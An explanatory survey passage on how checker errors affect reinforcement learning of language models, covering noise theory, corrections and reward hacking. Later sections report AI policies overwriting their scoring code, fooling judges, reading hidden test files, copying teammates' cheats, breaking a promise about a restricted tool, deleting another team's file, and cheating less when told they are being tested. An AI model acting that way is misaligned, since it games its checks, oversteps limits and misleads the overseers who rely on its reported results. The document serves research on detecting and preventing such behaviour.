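For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the original equation is then 28, but the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u. With u + x√3 on the left instead, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

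Expert-level problems can also contain errors, and fewer people can spot them. FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. According to abvx's *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, Epoch AI had to correct the set, remove broken problems and recalculate models' scores.

One remedy is to prove the reference answers. *RePro* (2026) rewrites existing problems, translates them into Lean and keeps only those whose answers it can prove. This removes many calculation errors, but it also removes problems the system can't prove, and the result still depends on the translation. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar method that translates a model's answers into Lean and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%.

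### Questions without a checkable answer

Many questions don't have a short answer that a program could check. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had an answer that rules could check, meaning a single number or term. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. The reference answers in their own mathematics test often mixed the result with an explanation and averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with 1.3 words in MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

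Competition mathematics has exceptions too. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised a set of olympiad problems by hand. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, they edited 14.6% of the problems and marked 5.6% as non-standard. Some of the non-standard problems required a proof or an estimate, some depended on an image, and others had no reference answer.

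Answers to the request to explain opportunity cost are even harder to check. A judge can look for particular points, perhaps using a written list of criteria, but someone has to decide which points matter. Checking the primes question doesn't require anyone to make that decision. A closeness score also avoids it, but only by treating the wording of one example reply as the standard.

### Checking a policy that keeps changing

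Most of these error rates were measured on fixed sets of responses. During training, the policy changes after every update, so a checker that worked well on its early outputs may do worse on later ones.

Huang and colleagues compared responses from models of different strength and found that the Hugging Face program had lower recall for the stronger reasoning models, averaging 0.92, than for the weaker models. The stronger models could solve harder problems, whose answers were often more complicated and harder to match. As a policy improves, rules may therefore reject more of its right answers.

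Xu and colleagues tracked the checker's errors during training on 5,000 difficult questions. By the end, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer for about half of the questions. This count is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the checker's error rate had stayed the same. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts at each step.

Wrong answers can also become harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of judges that had no reference answer. The share of wrong answers that a judge correctly rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers became stronger, presumably because the stronger models' mistakes were more plausible. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, and judges with a reference answer may be less affected.

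When the reward rises, developers may not be able to tell whether the policy is solving more problems or producing more wrong answers that the checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect these wrong answers. Detecting them then requires further evidence about correctness, for example from auditing some of the responses.

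### What closeness gets wrong

Closeness to a reference is easier to measure mainly because it doesn't require determining whether an answer is right. When developers use closeness as a substitute for correctness, they get both of the errors that checkers make, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, often in a more severe form.

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should take the drug with food." The response "The patient should not take the drug with food" adds one word and has a Jaccard similarity of 0.875. "Swallow each tablet during a meal" gives the right advice but scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference. More sophisticated measures would recognise some of the paraphrase, but a fluent response with one crucial error can still be very close to the reference. Some false negatives of answer-matching rules also come from comparing form instead of meaning,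 as when a program rejects 45° because the reference is π/4.

Su and colleagues compared the two approaches in training. One reward was 1 if the reference answer appeared in the response and 0 otherwise. The other was the Jaccard similarity between the reference answer and the response, which measures word overlap. On their mathematics test, the model scored 43.4% before this training, 57.2% after training with the matching rule, and 41.7% after training with Jaccard similarity, so rewarding word overlap made it slightly worse.

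## What do a checker's errors do to learning?

A checker's errors do the most damage when the policy can learn to cause them. If a judge accepts any response that opens with a certain phrase, training can teach the policy to write that phrase. Many other errors are random or come from something the policy doesn't control, such as a wrong reference answer or a missing test. A policy can often learn despite these errors, and a short calculation gives a first estimate of how much they slow it down.

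### How much of the reward survives

A checker's false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of right answers it rejects. We assume for now that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or the wording.

A right answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong answer earns 1 with probability ρ⁺. If r* is the reward a perfect checker would give (1 or 0), both cases fit into one formula, which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use as their starting point:

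average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

The first term is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.05, so J, the difference, is 0.75. If the policy gets a quarter of its rollouts right, the mean reward is 0.2375. Before any division by the standard deviation, a right answer's average advantage is 0.5625, compared with 0.75 under a perfect checker, and a wrong answer's is −0.1875, compared with −0.25. Both are 75% of their values under a perfect checker. In the MATH-500 comparison described earlier,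 J was about 0.90 for the answer-matching rules and 0.50 for the language model judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects a whole training run. They treated the possible responses to a prompt as a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong, and derived how GRPO moves probability between them. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks. If J is zero, training doesn't move the policy in any direction on average. If J is below zero, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training makes the policy worse. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker, but on this theory it reaches the same result.

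A checker with a positive J can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose the checker described above grades a question that the policy gets right once in a hundred attempts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it accepts 8 of the 10 right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so roughly six out of seven rewards go to wrong answers. The policy still improves on average, because a right answer is 16 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

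### Normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty

The simple rule is exact only when the algorithm does nothing but subtract the mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the checker's errors change too. El Mansouri and colleagues showed that the errors multiply the update by J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. For a question the policy gets right a quarter of the time, the example checker gives a factor of 0.76, almost the same as J. For the question it gets right once in a hundred attempts, the factor is only 0.32, because nearly all the true rewards are 0 and a few false positives more than double the standard deviation.

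Clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, can also change how a checker's errors affect learning. Rad and colleagues found that clipping hardly matters as long as each update is small. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) showed that opposite rewards stop cancelling once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes the limit. If the limit is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.3, an advantage of +1 contributes 1.2 to the objective, while an advantage of −1 contributes −1.3. The sum is −0.1 instead of zero, so even completely random rewards can have a systematic effect on the policy.

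Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, without a KL penalty, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% for any positive J. With the penalty, the policy settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a checker's errors weaken the reward. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy with β at 0.5, training with a perfect checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by 7.4, but a checker with a J of 0.75 multiplies them by only 4.5. A reference policy that is right 25% of the time would end up at 71% with the perfect checker and 60% with the other, and further training would not close the gap. The very small values of β in recent recipes make this loss negligible.

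### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 problems, using groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. During training, they flipped the unit tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates, and they ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

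| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at zero, as the theory predicts. It is less clear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores were still well apart.

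The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives cost more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training points the other way, since it predicts that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. But these runs were short, and most answers were still wrong. In that situation, false positives add far more variation to the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages more. At 13% accuracy, the theory puts the average gap between a right and a wrong answer's advantage at 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. (It assumes a large group. With eight rollouts the difference would be smaller.)

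Plesner and colleagues looked at how errors cluster. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 MBPP problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each rollout for the share of tests it passed. Then they flipped 10% of the results in four ways: one test result at a time, all the results of a single rollout, the results of one test for all 16 rollouts in a group, or every result in a group.

| Final score on correct tests | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
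|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group flipped | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test flipped across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout flipped | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results flipped | 0.852 | 0.864 |

At the same average error rate, errors that flipped a whole group's results did less harm than errors that flipped individual rollouts. When every result in a group flips, every advantage changes sign, so the update is exactly backwards 10% of the time and right the other 90%, which leaves 80% of the clean update on average. When a single rollout flips, its position relative to the rest of the group changes, and normalisation then distorts the other rollouts' advantages too. Several of these settings were run only once or twice, so the smaller differences may be chance.

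The team then raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. The score averaged over two late evaluations was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50% it fell to 0.355, and results differed greatly between runs. These results don't establish 20% or 30% as a safe limit, and Plesner and colleagues decline to state one. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. A fixed penalty for responses without a code block also stayed correct, so part of the reward was never noisy.

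Other models tolerate fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for some questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on a set of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.

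Some of that second loss may come from the training setup, because El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and switched clipping off. In a shorter test on another model, with milder errors, restoring the usual clipping limits raised the score from 51.3% to 57.0%. J seems to predict the direction of learning fairly well, but not how much a particular model will lose.

### Errors that come back every time

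In most of these experiments, each error was random and independent, so a policy might get the correct reward the next time it answered the same question. Real errors often persist across epochs, as when a reference answer is wrong.

Suppose the answer key for the primes question lists 78 instead of 77. Of the eight rollouts described earlier, two had 77, three had 78, two had 75 and one had 86. The checker now rejects both right answers and accepts three of the six wrong ones. For this question, ρ⁻ is 100%, ρ⁺ is 50% and J is −0.5, so training teaches the policy to count 1 as a prime. If the key listed 500, no rollout would match it, so all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect. A wrong reference answer is therefore most harmful when it matches a mistake the policy already tends to make.

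Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When given several attempts at a problem, the trained model was also less likely than the untrained one to solve it at least once.

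Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and redrew the flips each time, so mistaken updates in opposite directions tended to cancel. Zhu and Kang's errors always rewarded the same wrong answer, and more training only reinforced it. This difference explains much of why one team calls an imperfect verifier good enough while the other calls noisy data destructive. The measurements also conflict less than the titles do. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 4 points, and making every reference answer wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by 9.

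Persistent errors can also be fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training with MBPP's incomplete tests. The false positives (wrong programs that passed the tests) raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently found no general way to produce them.

In another study the survey covers, language model judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than before training, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. A judge that was right 81% of the time would normally have a clearly positive J if its errors were random, so they probably were not. Noisy rewards can also harm performance outside the training task. In one experiment with noisy mathematics rewards, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from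 73.9 to 43.9.

### Random rewards that raised scores

According to the theory, a reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, and a model learns nothing from it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports an apparent exception. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

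Shao and colleagues argued that the effect came from clipping, which strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which suits these problems. The clipping limits favour likely tokens. With an ε of 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so clipping never stops a positive advantage from raising it. A negative advantage stops lowering it at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach the limit in both directions. Random rewards could therefore raise the probability of tokens the model already preferred.

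Another group suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. So random rewards might have helped the model recall solutions it had memorised.

Chen and colleagues (2026) disputed the clipping explanation. They calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to provide a learning signal, and they found similar gains in some models outside the Qwen family. In their view, whether random rewards help depends on how strong the original model is.

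These studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. The contamination result at least gives a good reason to distrust MATH-500 scores for this model. The effect doesn't seem to carry over to programming. When Rad and colleagues set J to zero for a different Qwen model, with clipping on, its programming score rose by only 0.6 points.

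The dispute also weakens some of the evidence that policies tolerate errors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a model can gain 20 points from random rewards, a small drop in its score under noisy rewards doesn't show that it learned from the correct ones. Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out of their experiments partly for this reason.

### Correcting for known error rates

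If developers know a checker's error rates, they can adjust its rewards so that the average comes out right. El Mansouri and colleagues replaced each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / J

For the checker with error rates of 5% and 20%, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, and a rejected one gets about −0.07. A right answer averages 1 (0.80 × 1.27 − 0.20 × 0.07, before rounding), and a wrong one averages 0. Standard GRPO would undo this adjustment because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. The team therefore either left out the division or divided by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without checker errors.

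The researchers tried the method with reward models trained to grade mathematics, including the one above that rejected 39% of right answers. Correcting for that model's errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on school word problems from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain with any of the reward models. Other gains in mathematics, without the division, were 2 to 5 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

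The method needs labelled data to estimate the checker's error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training questions for this and made the wrong answers by altering correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, in which case the true false-positive rate would be higher than estimated.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing noise. The team used one pair of rates for all questions, so without the division the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This can't change how rollouts in a group rank, but it strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as lowering β would. That may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with noisy, corrected rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

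Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues (2025), that needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model for a second check. With real checkers, the correction added between 1.2 and 2.8 points. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even when they supplied the true error rates, because a single rate can't describe errors that always occur on some questions and never on others.

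### Checking rejected answers again

During training, developers can also have a language model recheck answers that the rules reject. In this hybrid checker, the model can only overturn rejections.

Xu and colleagues measured how often wrong rejections leave every answer in a group with a score of zero, so that GRPO learns nothing from that group. Early in training, about 50% of groups had no right answer according to the rules, but only 35% had none according to the language models used as annotators. The rules therefore wasted about 15% of the questions, and these tended to be hard ones, where a single right answer has the largest advantage.

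The team trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recognise right answers that the rules had rejected. Using it during training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. Training with TinyV took 6% longer.

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came from one benchmark, which the team had built from questions with hard-to-check answers. Its score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its scores on the other three changed by about a point in either direction. The rules were also known to fail on the training questions. TinyV clearly helps with such questions, but the gain on ordinary ones may be small.

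Huang and colleagues used an untrained model of the same size for the second check and trained Qwen2.5-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems. The average score over six benchmarks was 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, and longer training didn't close the gap. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

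A second check can also add false positives. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and a model then checks every answer the rules reject. If the model accepts 60% of the right answers it checks, the false-negative rate falls to 8%. If it also accepts 2% of the wrong answers it checks, J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) rises from 0.75 to 0.85. If it accepts 10% of them, J rises only to 0.78, because the rules send 95% of all wrong answers to the model.

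A more accurate second checker may not help. Gupta and Joshi cite one that was far better than the rules at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own second checker, which raised its precision and recall on a fixed set of responses. The policy trained with it reached 55.6%, lower than with the checker before fine-tuning. During training, the policy learned to write responses that the fine-tuned checker wrongly accepted.

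## Is a checker harder to game than a learned reward model?

DeepSeek-AI chose fixed rules over a learned reward model for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs. Retraining those models to keep up would also have taken more resources and made training more complex. DeepSeek-AI had no such rules for general requests, so it used a reward model for them, but only briefly. Longer training against that model could lead to reward hacking, where the policy scores well without doing the intended task.

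The weakness was already well known. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied it using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the large one's preferences and optimised policies against the small ones. The scores from the small models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

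A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it overrates some replies and underrates others. Early in training, the policy can raise its score by writing better replies. Once it has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining gain comes from replies that the reward model overrates.

A checker seems to avoid this problem, since a wrong answer earns no reward however well the policy presents it. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's claim that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is nearly true for short answers with a correct reference. In the MATH-500 comparison described earlier, the answer-matching rules accepted no wrong answers, so a policy would have had nothing to exploit in that sample.

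### Gaps in deterministic checkers

Other checkers follow fixed rules but can still be gamed, because they test only part of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state a general rule. Suppose 3, 9 and 12 are labelled "yes" and 4 and 10 are labelled "no". A good answer is "multiples of 3". But a checker that only compares labels will also accept "yes for 3, 9 and 12, otherwise no", which lists the examples instead of stating a general rule.

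Models trained with RLVR often gave such lists. Gupta and Joshi report that one model gave them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run on these tasks, the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

A policy that can run commands may be able to change the checker itself. Gupta and Joshi describe two studies in which the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. In one, hacking appeared in a minority of cases, but in those it peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. In the other, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

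*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a 2026 audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, gives an idea of how common such gaps are. Researchers told three frontier models to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and didn't show them the checker's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, the figure measures how many tasks are open to cheating. A policy in ordinary training might find shortcuts in fewer tasks.

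### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, gives some protection against overoptimisation, but how much depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the frozen copy writes a certain kind of bad reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all other replies. According to the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, training multiplies the odds of the bad reply by exp(2/β). The bad reply then makes up about 0.5% of the policy's output when β is 0.5, 69% when β is 0.2, and nearly all of it when β is 0.1.

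The penalty discourages rare outputs, whether they are good or bad, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a cheat also prevents a correct method that is equally rare. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

It helps that a checker's reward has an upper limit. An accepted cheat earns 1, the same as a right answer, whereas a reward model may score a bad reply above every good one. If the frozen copy solves a question 20% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, the ideal policy keeps that 20 to 1 ratio for any β. As β approaches zero, right answers approach 95% of the output and cheats 5%. But if the frozen copy solves a question only 0.1% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, cheats approach 91%.

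This calculation assumes a penalty and assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats successfully scores as well as one that always solves the problem. DeepSeek-R1's β was too small to rule out any cheat that the policy could find. DeepSeek-AI also kept replacing the frozen copy, so a cheat learned before a replacement would incur no extra penalty afterwards. The recent recipes that omit the penalty depend entirely on the checker having no errors that the policy can exploit.

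### When a false positive becomes exploitable

A systematic false positive has a trigger, a property of a response that makes the checker accept a wrong answer. Whether training will exploit the trigger depends on two conditions. The policy must already produce it sometimes, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what appears in the rollouts. Responses with the trigger must also receive higher reward than the policy's other responses.

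Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. They trained two small open models for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts per question, and then measured how often each model answered new questions correctly.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
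|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did much less harm than the systematic ones. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, nearly every rollout was earning the reward by about step 50. Few groups then had differing rewards for the policy to learn from, so it kept the skill it had gained but stopped improving.

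The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum correctly. Responses containing "python" tended to include some code and then an invented result, so rewarding that word taught the policy to stop doing arithmetic. In one case, it gave about −33.05 for the sum above.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others in their groups, and negative if less often. The team then did 51 more training runs on OLMo 3, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

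Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage but very different results. "Reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of the original model's responses. The policy trained with it kept repeating the prompt and got 2% of its answers right. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and the policy trained with it dropped the phrase and got 89% right. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, as "Certainly" had.

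Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect. The error was also harmless when the checker accepted the word only half the time. A wrong answer containing the word then earns half a point on average, which is less than the policy earns by trying to solve the problem once it is right more than half the time. When the checker accepted the word 80% of the time, the Qwen3 policy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

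A checker's average error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of an exploitable error. The team showed this by having the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates. J, which works fairly well for random errors, has the same limitation.

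Systematic false negatives did less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

Using a perfect checker at every tenth step also prevented most of the loss in the runs that had plateaued. The "python" run still collapsed on that schedule, but it recovered when every second step used the perfect checker. Even then, most policies kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The study uses one arithmetic task with planted errors, so it shows how exploitation works but doesn't measure how often real checkers allow it. The main results also held on a larger model, OLMo 3 32B.

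### Judges that a policy learned to fool

A language model judge is a checker because it decides whether an answer is right, but it is also a learned model and has the weaknesses of one. The second checker that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned was such a judge. Their policy learned to fool it after fine-tuning had raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

During the policy's training, Gupta and Joshi compared the judge's rewards with verdicts from GPT-4o, which served as an independent standard. They estimate that the two diverged at about step 450. After that, the judge's reward kept rising even though the policy was no longer solving more problems, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the policy was still improving.

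This judge was generative, meaning it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a discriminative judge, which returns a verdict directly, and found no reward hacking. That fits their earlier tests, in which meaningless text fooled generative judges much more often than discriminative ones. But this was only one run, in mathematics, and a policy might find other errors in a discriminative judge with longer training.

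Policies have found very crude ways to satisfy a judge. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase with no answer after it. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the habit was fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge and didn't collapse, so whether a policy finds an exploit can depend on chance. (Policies have also gamed reward models that score each step of the reasoning.)

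### Cheating by finished models

Developers rarely publish enough detail about their training runs for outsiders to see what the policy exploited. Researchers can instead give a finished model a task that allows cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report of this kind, described models from several developers that had modified tests or scoring code to get higher scores.

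Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, made such cheating easier to detect. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitor recorded any access to those files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether the model had cheated. Each model attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, four of which are shown in the table.

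| Runs in which the model accessed the files | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Also told of an information leak | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 16.3% |

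Roth and colleagues regard the second column as the most realistic, because developers can ask a model not to cheat but can't list flaws they don't know about. The first column is harder to interpret because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

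The rates are a lower bound on cheating in these tasks, since the monitor covered only the planted files. They also don't predict how often models cheat in other ways. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by breaking the instructions, four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

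Newer models cheat less on some tests. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that those two companies' models had the seven lowest rates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

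These figures mainly compare companies at one moment. The score also covers behavior other than gaming a checker. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. But the results do show that current training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, since all these companies use reinforcement learning heavily.

A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models across peralice's wider set of tests,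 so the improvement may be partly real.

Agents that work in groups may learn a cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The agents received no training in between, so the examples alone were enough. If agents can read each other's submissions during training, a cheat that a policy would rarely produce alone could become common enough for the reward to reinforce.

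### Whether training teaches a model to seek reward

A policy can exploit a checker by repeating behavior that was rewarded, without any concept of a checker. It can also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

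The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then favors completing the task over honesty more than the second does, the belief about the grader must outweigh the belief about the leadership.

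They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Promises broken | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
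| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning on documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The fine-tuning showed that it would keep its promises if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also tended to grow during the run, while that of other authorities changed comparatively little.

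*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports a check of the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On a choice between two coding styles, that training raised the difference from 33 to 86 points. The account also warns against equating reward hacking with reward-seeking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

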